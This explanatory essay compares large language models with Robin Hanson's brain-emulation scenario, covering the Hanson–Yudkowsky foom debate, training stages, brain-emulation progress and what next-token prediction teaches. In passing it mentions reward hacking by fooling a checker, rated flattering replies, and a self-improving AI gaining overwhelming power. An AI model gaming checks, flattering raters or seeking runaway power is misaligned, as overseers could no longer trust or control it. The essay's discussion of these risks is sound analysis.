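# Large language models as human-imitating minds and the emulation-first picture

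## The emulation-first picture and how language models are made

A whole brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular person's scanned brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. A large language model is a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output) that developers train on text, most of it written by people. Nobody has built an em yet, but language models are in daily use, answering questions, writing software and doing a growing share of office work.

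The economist Robin Hanson has argued since at least 2008 that emulations of human brains, or ems, would probably arrive before any other machine able to do most human work. On this emulation-first picture, the first advanced machine minds would be copies of people, and they would think, work and want things much as people do. Language models are made without brain scans, but they too get most of their material from human minds, through what people have written. Some parts of the picture may therefore apply to them and others may not.

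### The em scenario

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, defined an em as an artificial signal-processing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in a particular human brain. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he said that building one would require brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals, and cheap computers. None of these was good enough at the time, but he guessed that all of them would be within roughly a century. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide on AI and uploading, describes the process as scanning the brain, turning the scans into a model of its relevant structures, and then running the model on sufficient hardware.

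Hanson explained the idea to Horgan with an analogy. Suppose a useful program runs only on an old computer. A programmer could watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same thing. Or the programmer could write an emulator, which is software that makes a new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. Writing the emulator requires understanding the old computer well, but not the program. In the analogy, brain cells correspond to the old computer and the mind corresponds to the program.

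Horgan objected that scientists cannot explain brains, so engineers can hardly expect to emulate them. Hanson replied that explanation comes in degrees, that engineers have built working replacements for many body parts nobody fully understands, and that building an em requires understanding only how each cell type handles signals. The reply seems right, but it relies heavily on accurate cell models. If they omit a slow chemical process that memory depends on, the em may not work at all, and high-level theory would not help engineers find out why.

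If the cell models are good, the method makes the copy behave like the original. Each modelled cell responds as the real one would and the connections are the same, so the whole emulation turns the same inputs into the same outputs. Memories, skills, temperament and desires are copied along with the wiring. Hanson told Horgan that a programmer can write goals into an ordinary program explicitly, but ems inherit theirs from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", including desires that no longer serve any purpose.

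Ems also stay human partly because no one knows how to make them anything else. Hanson assumed that nobody could usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks, because complex brains remain poorly understood. He expected ems to age in a human way, with their minds growing inflexible with experience. After a few centuries of subjective time, they could no longer compete with younger ems and would have to retire.

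An em's circumstances differ from a human's. Anyone with blank hardware and access to an em can make a copy, which starts with the same memories and habits and then diverges. An em can run a thousand times faster than a human, at a cost roughly in proportion to its speed. An employer can train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Hanson called all the copies of one original a clan, and he expected a thousand or so highly productive clans to earn most of the wages. Copies that start in the morning and end or retire by evening would do much of the work. Cheap copying would keep pay near subsistence (for an em, mainly the cost of hardware and power), while the economy doubled every few weeks.

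He offered all this as a scenario. He told Horgan that a future with even a one percent chance of happening deserves a book, and that this one met that standard. He later said it was much more likely than that.

### The foom debate

Eight years before the book, Hanson had set out part of this view in a blog exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities. Both men thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that its effects would have almost no precedent. They disagreed modestly about the route. Hanson guessed that emulation would succeed first, and Yudkowsky guessed that AI designed directly by programmers would. They disagreed far more about whether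 a single designed AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent. Yudkowsky imagined a small team that finds a few deep insights and builds "a brain in a box in a basement" that can rewrite its own code and get better at rewriting it each time. Hanson answered that innovation mostly comes from very many small contributions, and that the first farmers and the first industrialists gained only a modest lead because their neighbours traded with them and copied them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Yudkowsky's process as one that might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, and Hanson's as one that would take decades.

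The disagreement rested on a dispute about what makes a mind powerful, which is the part of the exchange that bears most directly on language models. Yudkowsky stressed architecture, and argued in 2011 that because chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans yet take no part in the economy, a small difference in design must matter enormously. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build a working AI. Hanson stressed content and compared minds to cities. New York is badly laid out, he said, but nobody could beat it by building a better street plan in the desert, because the city's strength lies in all the particular things that people do there. He thought machines were far behind people and would stay behind unless they could somehow inherit the content of human minds.

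Emulation would transfer all of that inheritance, but Hanson's argument doesn't require scanning brains. People have also put what they know and think into writing, and language model developers start from that writing.

### How a language model is made

Developers train a language model in stages, which often overlap and vary in order and mix between companies. Four kinds of training recur, and people contribute something different to each.

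Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. For example, if the text reads "She dropped the glass and it broke", a network that gave "broke" a probability of one quarter gets a penalty of 1.39, while one that gave it one half gets 0.69. The training program slightly adjusts all the network's parameters to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns whatever helps it predict the next token, and nobody writes rules for grammar, arithmetic or how an insulted person replies.

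People supply nearly everything in pretraining except the learning itself. They wrote the encyclopaedias, novels, scientific papers, computer programs and forum arguments, and engineers chose which of these to include, now adding some machine-written text too. The resulting base model will continue almost any document in almost any voice. Unlike an em, which copies one person, it is fitted to the output of millions. The builders of an em also copy the mechanism that produces the behaviour, cell by cell, whereas pretraining only scores how well the network's predictions match the text. It doesn't directly require the network to reach those predictions as a human would.

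A base model makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper does. Developers therefore train it next to imitate good replies to sample requests, applying the same prediction penalty to the replies. This gives the model a stable persona, a character it produces consistently, usually a polite and knowledgeable helper. In the simplest version, people write the replies, so both the wording and the manner come from them. Developers also use replies from another, often stronger, model, which is called distillation. In that case, the human contribution to the replies reaches the new model indirectly.

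The next step is learning from human ratings. Raters pick the better of two replies to the same request. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B equals 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores give an even chance, and a two-point lead for A gives a chance of about 88 percent. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

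At this stage, people rate the model's replies instead of writing them. This loosens the tie to human behaviour, since a reply that no rater could have written may still be rated highly, and so may a flattering one. Developers commonly limit how much the model changes by subtracting a penalty from the score, equal to β times a measure of how far its probabilities have moved since the stage began. A smaller β lets training raise the score further by moving the model away from its imitative starting point. Some developers also use another model to do much of the rating, judging replies against written principles. For those ratings, people contribute only the principles and the choice of judge.

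The remaining kind of training is RL on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving a math problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes a chain of thought, which is the intermediate text before an answer, and then the answer. A checker marks the answer right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce whatever text preceded right answers. This requires no human examples of the reasoning. People still choose the tasks and write the checker, sometimes with a model's help, and the model begins its search for better methods with habits that people supplied through the earlier stages of training. But a method no person would use receives the same reward as a textbook method if the checker accepts the answer. So does a trick that fools the checker, which researchers call reward hacking.

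Human influence is therefore strong at the start of this process and more indirect towards the end. Pretraining and imitation train a model to produce text like that written by people, while RL trains it to produce whatever scores well. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the early influence remains.

### Seven claims

An em is a copy of a working brain, so it reasons like a person, has a person's range of skills and wants what a person wants. A language model isn't copied from a brain, and it could have some of these traits without the others. It might write like a human but have alien goals, or have decent human values but a very odd spread of abilities. It is therefore better to split the question of whether language models are "like ems" into separate claims, since some could be true and others false.

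1. Human-derived minds come before designed ones. Hanson's argument in 2008 had two halves: trends put emulation about two to six decades away, and most veteran AI researchers thought success by direct coding lay many decades off. The window for emulation opens only in 2028, so the first half has not yet failed. The second half gave way, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* already noted that machine learning had progressed much faster than brain uploading. But language models fit neither of the routes that Hanson and Yudkowsky compared. Engineers designed the network and the training rule, while most of the content came from human writing, and a verdict on this claim depends on which of those one counts.

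2. Nobody need understand the mind in order to build it. For an em, knowledge of the cells is enough. For a language model, the corresponding knowledge is the training procedure, which its developers understand well because they wrote it.

3. The resulting mind thinks in humanlike ways. Hanson gave ems the "same mental habits and styles" as their originals. Matching answers are weak evidence for this in a language model, because a system fitted to human text could reach a human answer by other means. The mistakes it makes and the computations inside it tell more.

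4. Its abilities are all-round. An em of a good accountant can also notice that a client is upset, because the accountant could. Hanson relied on this breadth when he had ems displace humans in almost all jobs. A jagged profile, far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others that people find about equally hard, would count against the claim.

5. It carries human values. This is a claim about the human range of desires, and it falls short of a promise that ems would agree with people alive today. Hanson expected them to reject many values that his readers hold dear and to drift back towards the culture of farming societies, as poverty and competition returned. A language model could likewise have recognisably human values and still have ones that most of its users do not share.

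6. Copies work as self-owning agents at subsistence wages. Hanson allowed that em slavery was possible but thought that low wages would remove most of the profit in it. The claim rests on assumptions about markets (strong competition, little regulation) as well as on the nature of the minds. It also has two parts that can separate, since a worker can be very cheap to copy and run without owning anything, itself included.

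7. No single project pulls far ahead. What matters here is locality, the degree to which a jump in AI ability stays inside one project instead of spreading across many.

The claim about locality is part of Hanson's side of the foom debate, not part of the em scenario, and people have held either view without the other. Carl Shulman's guest post in the 2008 exchange, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", combines Hanson's technology with the kind of hard takeoff Yudkowsky expected. Paul Christiano, whom the Astral Codex Ten essay treats as Hanson's successor on the gradual side, expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His forecast does not depend on ems. Language models could therefore show that Hanson was wrong about emulation but right about locality, or the reverse.

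## Building a mind without understanding it

Emulation and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, including language models) both assume that engineers can reproduce an ability by copying something that has it or fitting a model to its behavior, even if nobody can explain how the ability works. Many early AI researchers assumed they had to understand an ability first. They tried to work out how an expert diagnoses an illness, for example, and then wrote the steps into a program by hand.

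The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the idea "competence without comprehension" and credited it to Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Natural selection made eyes without knowledge of optics. Turing showed that a machine could do arithmetic correctly by following simple steps, without understanding what a number is. The phrase can describe a maker or a product that lacks understanding, but the claim that people can build a mind without understanding it is only about the maker. An em of a bridge engineer would understand bridges as well as the engineer did, even if nobody at the company running it could explain how.

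Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the engineering case in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but simpler programs that used far more computing power for search or learning later overtook them. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that researchers should build only the methods that can find and capture them. He chose the cases himself, and his argument still requires people to understand the learning methods. Language models have since become the best-known example of the pattern, although they use a great deal of human knowledge, which they learn from text instead of from rules that programmers wrote.

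Yudkowsky had attacked the premise during the foom debate, in his post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". He described a conversation with an enthusiast who liked neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that ignorance is a fact about the observer, so it can't be what makes the network succeed. He said that people need the concept of lift to build a flying machine, and that knowing only that birds somehow fly is a poor start. He also warned that if people did manage to build an AI without understanding it, they would have no grounds for expecting a good outcome.

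Language models are evidence against his view about ability, because their developers built systems that write essays and debug programs without a theory of how to do either. Researchers have worked out some of what happens inside the models, but only after the models worked. His warning about outcomes holds up much better, because knowing the training rule does not let a developer deduce what the trained model will do in an untested situation.

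### Copying parts and fitting outputs

Emulation and deep learning use the system they start from differently. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, describes how researchers would build an em. They first record which neurons fire and when in a living brain, using electrodes or fluorescent markers. They may also switch chosen neurons on with light to see which others respond. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick and image the slices, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then sort the cells into types, give them equations, set the numbers in those equations and run the model, preferably in a simulated or robotic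 body.

One of the simplest equations in use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

τ d*V*/d*t* = *V*₀ − *V* + *I*

Here *V* is the cell's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting voltage, and *I* is the input from other neurons, weighted by the strength of each connection. The constant τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest. When *V* crosses a threshold, the cell fires, passes a signal to the neurons it connects to, and resets. More detailed models also include ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out of the cell. In all these models, the modeller can say what each number stands for in the brain.

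The engineers who train a language model cannot generally say this about its parameters. They start with random values, written together as θ, and compute *L*(θ), the average prediction penalty over a batch of text. The training program then works out the gradient ∇*L*(θ), which gives the effect on the penalty of a tiny increase in each parameter, and applies the update

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ)

where η is a small step size. If raising a parameter would raise the penalty, the program lowers it, and the reverse. This is gradient descent. Nobody decides what any parameter will be for, and it need not correspond to anything in the people who wrote the text.

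Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished simulation from emulation in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues adopt their terms in their survey. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a simulation built by training a language model on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing. The diary contains too little information to reconstruct the brain that produced it.

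The difference matters most in new situations. Suppose a brain's next state depends on its present state and its current input, so that *s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ). If the em's builders reproduce *F* exactly, the em will respond as the original would to any input, including new ones. A low prediction penalty shows only that the network does well on text like its training text, and two networks with the same penalty can behave very differently on other text. If researchers scanned a nurse a year before a new disease appeared, her em would respond to it with her judgement and her bad habits. A network fitted to her case notes might do just as well, or better, but a good training score wouldn't guarantee it.

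The em's guarantee depends on accurate parts, though, and small errors can build up. If the model's *F* is off by at most ε at each step, and the system multiplies existing differences by at most *K* per step, then the gap after *n* steps is at most ε(*K*ⁿ − 1)/(*K* − 1). If *K* is below 1, this bound levels off. If *K* is 1.1, the gap could reach about 138,000 times ε after a hundred steps. Builders don't need an exact match, because a person's reactions vary from day to day anyway. But they need the errors to resemble that ordinary variation rather than brain damage, and they can't determine from the formula whether the errors do.

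Emulation also involves some fitting. Modellers tune the equations for cells and connections until the model reproduces recorded activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings are often consistent with more than one set of values. A cell model could therefore fit its recordings and still go wrong under an unfamiliar hormone level. Fitting a neuron is easier than fitting a whole person, though, because a neuron has a narrower range of inputs and experimenters can stimulate it directly. The diary example also leaves out that language models train on the writing of millions of people, so fewer questions are wholly new to them, and a network trained hard enough to predict people may come to model some of how they think. In practice, the two methods are therefore more alike than their definitions suggest, although only emulation tries to reproduce the causes of behaviour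 directly.

### How far emulation has got

No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell resolution. The table gives Zanichelli and colleagues' September 2025 findings for five species, with approximate neuron counts added.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synapse level | Activity recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
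| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, corrected maps of a female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models predict feeding and grooming circuits |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, correction under way | About 80 percent of the brain | Mostly single circuits, such as eye control |
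| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About a million neurons | Proof of concept |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Tiny regions, in patients | Feasibility tests with simplified cells |

The fly is the best evidence so far that copying can work without much understanding. In 2024 Philip Shiu, one of the survey's authors, and colleagues published a model of the adult fly brain in which every neuron follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation and the connections come from the connectome. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts for feeding, even though nobody had programmed in a theory of feeding. The model is still some way from an emulated fly, because it does not learn and leaves out most of the chemistry that makes a hungry fly behave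 differently from a full one.

The roundworm is much less encouraging. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, yet an essay accompanying the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) acknowledges the sceptics' complaint that there is still no convincing digital worm. The essay replies that brain modelling started from a much weaker position twenty years ago, and that researchers now have complete maps of insect brains and far richer data. This is a fair account of progress, but it doesn't explain why a complete map has helped so little with the worm.

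Much of the explanation is that a connectome shows which cells connect but omits much of what they do to one another. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody can yet infer function directly from structure, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Candidates include gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), glia (brain cells other than neurons) and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond). Yudkowsky's point about lift applies here. Even if Hanson is right that builders need to understand only the cells, they still have to know which facts about the cells matter, and they don't yet.

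That uncertainty makes the hardware needed for a human em very hard to estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated in 2008 that a human emulation made of simple spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which they expected a million-dollar supercomputer to reach by 2019. Including the electrical behaviour of parts of each cell raised their estimates to 10²² operations per second and 2033, and modelling single molecules raised them to 10⁴³ and 2111. The dates span more than ninety years, mostly because of an open biological question about how much detail an emulation needs.

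Computers are already fast enough to simulate a mouse brain using fairly simple model cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this requires around 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single modern graphics chip can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, which takes several chips. They see the shortage of data as a more fundamental limit. The mouse map covers about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in roughly 0.2 percent of the brain, and people have checked only a small part of it. The human sample covers about 0.00007 percent of a brain and contains around 16,000 identified cells, of which researchers have fully corrected 104.

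Cost is also a constraint, though it is falling fast. The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects have cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost about $8.6 trillion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have cut the cost of correction to roughly that of imaging, at least for samples of about a cubic millimetre.

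Cheaper scanning would not solve the problem of recording living brains. Researchers can study a dead brain under a microscope for years but can record a living one only for short periods, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose that researchers learn how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, where they can measure both, and apply the result to mammals. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that human neurons follow rules that researchers can learn from much simpler animals, and nobody has tested that at the scale of a whole brain.

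The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". An institute scientist co-wrote the survey, so this estimate isn't an independent check on it. The field has also been too optimistic before. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project to simulate a rodent brain, said in 2009 that a functional artificial human brain could be built within ten years. Fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on emulation, by the survey's estimate, so a large increase in funding could speed up the work.

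### Which comes first

Less than a millionth of a human brain has been mapped even roughly, so the early end of Hanson's 2008 forecast for emulation looks out of reach. But the range runs to 2068, so emulation "a few decades" from now would still fall inside it, and the forecast may turn out reasonably well. He underestimated competing approaches to AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. He still expected progress to come mostly in small steps, as he had in the foom debate. He added that earlier booms had also produced impressive demonstrations, and that experienced researchers did not think human-level AI was close. He considered AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, a large step but in line with seventy years of computing history.

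Hanson says, though, that ems do not need to arrive first. *The Age of Em* gave at least a 5 percent chance that its analysis would usefully inform the future. He later raised this to 80 percent in "Why Age of Em Will Happen", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and offered to bet at even odds.

Hanson reasoned from how old technologies survive alongside new ones. People still walk and use wood, even though they have cars and steel. An old technology lasts when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies from use to use. Mental tasks, people and programs all vary enormously, so humans might keep many jobs long after computers did most of the work. But computer hardware keeps improving while brains don't, so humans could still lose nearly all their jobs. Ems would benefit from better hardware because they would run on the same machines as other software.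 Hanson expected them to displace humans quickly and then take back many of the jobs that humans had lost to programs.

Hanson also argued that brains are highly integrated, while programmers build software from separate modules. Modular software is smaller and quicker to build, but it decays faster as people change it. He concluded that matching brains at what they do best would take unrealistically large investments for a long time. He thought the book would still be a fairly good guide even if ems earned only 10 percent of world income soon after arriving.

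All this depends on what the rival software is like. Hanson expected many particular tools to accumulate, and he called the sudden breakthrough by one team, which he had argued against in the foom debate, "pretty crazy". Language models don't fit either description well. Several companies developed them over years, as he would have predicted, but a single trained network can translate, write programs and draft contracts. Programmers don't assemble these abilities from separate modules, so the network has at least some of the integration that he expected to find in brains. If these models keep broadening, there may be few jobs left for ems to take back, but his argument regains much of its strength if they stay strong at some tasks and oddly weak at others.

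Hanson's bet is hard to settle. He claimed that within some number of economic doublings after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, more than some share of world income would for a time pay for em work, and that the book would be a useful guide to that period. He specified neither the number of doublings nor the share. The doublings are also counted only from when cheap ems exist, so nothing language models do before then can settle the bet. They can still affect how likely the claim is to be true, and an 80 percent estimate that rests on the slow, piecemeal growth of software should fall when software becomes general much sooner than its author expected.

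Hanson has since grown less confident about the timing. According to *What if Cheap Emulations?* (Hanson, 2023), a summary of his talk at a workshop on emulation, he suggested that the age of ems could begin in the next century, after a transition of less than a decade. In February 2024, on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he compared ems with language models and also discussed how human brains resemble legacy software, the old programs that organisations keep running because they are hard to replace. The comparison with legacy software fits his earlier argument that an old, tangled system can be worth more than a clean new one.

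He went further in Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview recorded about ten years after the book. He said ems are "not obviously the first kind of AI", but he still saw a substantial chance that they would be the first to reach human level. He also said he chose to write about ems partly because they are the easiest kind of AI to predict, since people already know a great deal about human brains, whereas language models could still develop in a vast number of directions. Being easier to predict is a good reason to study ems but doesn't make them likely to arrive sooner.

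In the same interview, he said he had come to fear that the age of ems would arrive later than he had hoped. He thinks that a few very large cultures have replaced the many small ones that used to compete, that this has damaged humanity's ability to adapt, and that civilisation will probably decline before it recovers. Such a decline could interrupt work on both language models and brain scanning. Without such an interruption, ems could reach human level first only if language models and their successors fall short of it for the few decades that emulation seems to need.

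Some readers have concluded that language models took the ems' place. In *Welcome to the decade of Em*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Ozyrus (2023) predicted that companies would hire fleets of "Ems" to do the work of a marketing department. These would be built on AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model set and carry out its own tasks. They would do a job that ems were supposed to do, but they would not be copies of people, which was why Hanson expected ems to be humanlike. Brain copies will clearly not be the first widely useful machine minds, though. Expectations have reversed so far that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the same forum, asks whether ems could arrive in time to make the development of superintelligence less dangerous.

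## What training on human text should produce

An em would think like a person because its builders copied the parts that do the thinking. Developers of language models don't do this, so claim 3, that these models think in humanlike ways, needs other support. The usual argument is that a network can't become very good at predicting human writing without acquiring some of the mental habits behind it. Critics reply that predicting a writer's words is a different task from being that writer, and that a network might predict them in ways no person would recognise. Both arguments start from the pretraining penalty.

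### What the penalty rewards

The average of the −ln *p* penalty over a text is called the cross-entropy. In a given context, let *P*(*x*) be the frequency with which token *x* really comes next, and *Q*(*x*) the probability the network gives it. The average penalty splits into two parts:

−Σ *P*(*x*) ln *Q*(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*x*) ln *P*(*x*) + Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)]

The part that contains only *P* is the entropy of the text, which is how unpredictable the next token is even to a perfect predictor. The part with the ratio *P*/*Q* is the divergence between text and model. It is zero when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies and positive otherwise. Training can't lower the entropy, so it can only improve the network by reducing the divergence. A perfect network would give every token the probability it has in human text, including the tokens that make up misspellings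 and bad arguments. But the formula doesn't depend on how the network computes its probabilities.

Suppose a body of text comes from two authors in equal shares. One writes "colour" 90 percent of the time and "color" otherwise, while the other writes "colour" only 10 percent of the time. The network sees a passage without a name on it. Before either spelling appears, its best prediction is 50 percent. After one "colour", the chance that the passage is by the first author is

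(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and the best prediction for another "colour" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Neither author uses the word 82 percent of the time. A network that simply imitated the likelier author would predict 90 percent, and its average penalty at that point would be 0.50 instead of 0.47. Training therefore pushes the network to work out who is writing and to hedge while it is unsure. The authors never have to do that, since they know who they are.

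The result changes when the network writes the passage itself. It picks each spelling at random according to its own prediction, then treats that word as part of the context. If "colour" comes up first, another "colour" becomes likely, and a third even more likely. After ten words or so, the prediction has nearly always settled close to 90 or 10 percent. The passages look just like the work of one author or the other, in equal numbers. So the network's writing can match a particular author even though its predictions match no one's, and much of the argument about what language models are depends on whether people have the predictions or the writing in mind.

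### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. He imagined a web page that lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a program predicting it has to factor the products, which is vastly harder. Similarly, a network trained on a scientific paper has to guess the results before it reads them, although the scientists just wrote down what happened. The network also has to predict which nonsense a particular person will choose when asked for made-up words, and which mistakes a person will make. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if networks came to solve it by thinking as humans do.

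He was right that human writing sets no ceiling on a network's ability, as even his critics accept. A reply on the same forum disputed his inference from the task a network is trained on to the way it thinks. Brains also learn by reducing their errors in predicting what they will see, hear and feel, and they don't do this perfectly either. With unlimited resources, both tasks would amount to understanding everything that can be understood, but real learners have limited memory and time and have to use them where they help most. On this view, what a network learns depends much more on those limits and its data than on what a perfect score would require.

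The split in the penalty helps to sort Yudkowsky's examples. A product of two primes determines its factors, so once the network has read the product, the factors have no entropy, and an unlimited predictor would reduce the penalty on them to zero. A real network can't do this, and it learns almost nothing from them. Made-up words are close to pure noise for any realistic learner. But if a schoolchild always forgets to carry the one, the easiest way to predict her answers may be to do the sum without carrying. A network therefore learns little from most of the examples that demand superhuman ability, while the human errors it can learn push it somewhat toward copying the human procedure. Another commenter compared the situation to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in an unbreakable code. Perfect play would require breaking the code,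 so a trained network would win only a third of its games.

Yudkowsky's point about time is harder to answer. People often spend hours or days on a piece of text, but a network has to predict each token in one pass through its layers. That leaves no room to repeat the author's steps, so the network must find a shortcut, which may be very unlike what the author did. A chain of thought gives the model more room by letting it write out intermediate steps and read them back. Another participant in the discussion proposed a test of how much this helps, in which a model first predicts the outcome of a news story directly and then predicts how a person would reason about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, a good part of the model's ability comes from following steps that people take. He expected each method to forecast better on some questions, since models also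 have a lot of unspoken knowledge about how news stories go.

A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post complained that its title is about the trained network, while its argument is only about the training task. The reviewer added that the question was losing practical importance by 2024, because developers no longer trained models on human text alone.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses evolution to distinguish the task that shapes a mind from the thinking that mind does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum is thinking about the sum. The essay also relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensation and correcting its errors. On this theory, a child may learn addition partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".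 The comparison is a good argument against the claim that a system trained on prediction can't really be thinking, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a network thinks like a person. Predictive coding is still a disputed account of the brain, and children learn to predict physical events, such as burning a finger, as well as words.

A network trained to predict one token at a time can still think ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of chess, where predicting a player's next move well requires working out where the game is going. Most language models are also transformers, in which the computation for later tokens can draw on the computation for earlier ones. Training therefore shapes the earlier computation to help with later predictions, even if this makes the current prediction slightly worse.

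### Simulators and ghosts

The 2022 essay "Simulators", by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a trained network to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that happen under those laws. The laws determine where a stone lands without preferring any outcome. Similarly, a base model can continue a quarrel between a liar and a saint without being either of them.

This view divides claim 3 into two claims, because the characters could be humanlike even if the network isn't. The distinction hardly arises for an em, whose brain and character come from the same person. Yudkowsky allowed for the distinction when he compared the predictor to an actress. An actress who knows you well enough to play you and correctly guesses your mistakes need not be as error-prone as you are. His analogy differs from janus's comparison of the network to physics, because an actress has her own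 life and opinions and physics doesn't.

Some people expect more than convincing characters and think that networks trained on human output will come to approximate the circuits that produced it. They argue that a rule of thumb may fit some of the text but will fail elsewhere, so across trillions of tokens the mechanism that fits best should increasingly resemble the original. This is plausible where the brain and the network work under similar limits, but it is weak as a general rule because different mechanisms can produce the same output. A pocket calculator, for example, gets the same answers to multiplication problems as a careful schoolchild by an entirely different method. Brains also use slow cells with many feedback loops, while a transformer passes signals forward through a fixed stack of layers, so the most efficient circuit for one may be a poor choice for the other.

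Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared the origins of animal minds and language models. A baby zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has already set up its brain, whereas an untrained program controlling the same muscles would only twitch. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, argued that developers can't rerun evolution, so they use documents as a rough substitute. He has called pretraining "our crappy evolution". He calls the resulting models ghosts, meaning imperfect statistical copies of what humanity has written, with a lot of engineering on top. In his terms an em would be an animal, because copying the brain would also copy hunger, fear and the urge to sleep, whereas a language model starts with only what people have written about these things.

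### Goals and learning on the job

Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" warned against building human knowledge into machines, thinks that imitation leaves out the essential part of a mind. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that predicting so much text must require a model of the world. Sutton replied that the networks mimic people who have such a model, and that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He equates intelligence with the ability to achieve goals, and he denied that the networks have any, because predicting the next token changes nothing in the world. He also objected that a deployed model doesn't change when events differ from its predictions.

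Patel objected that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that people and machines have to learn about the physical world by acting in it. They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so the young must copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels.

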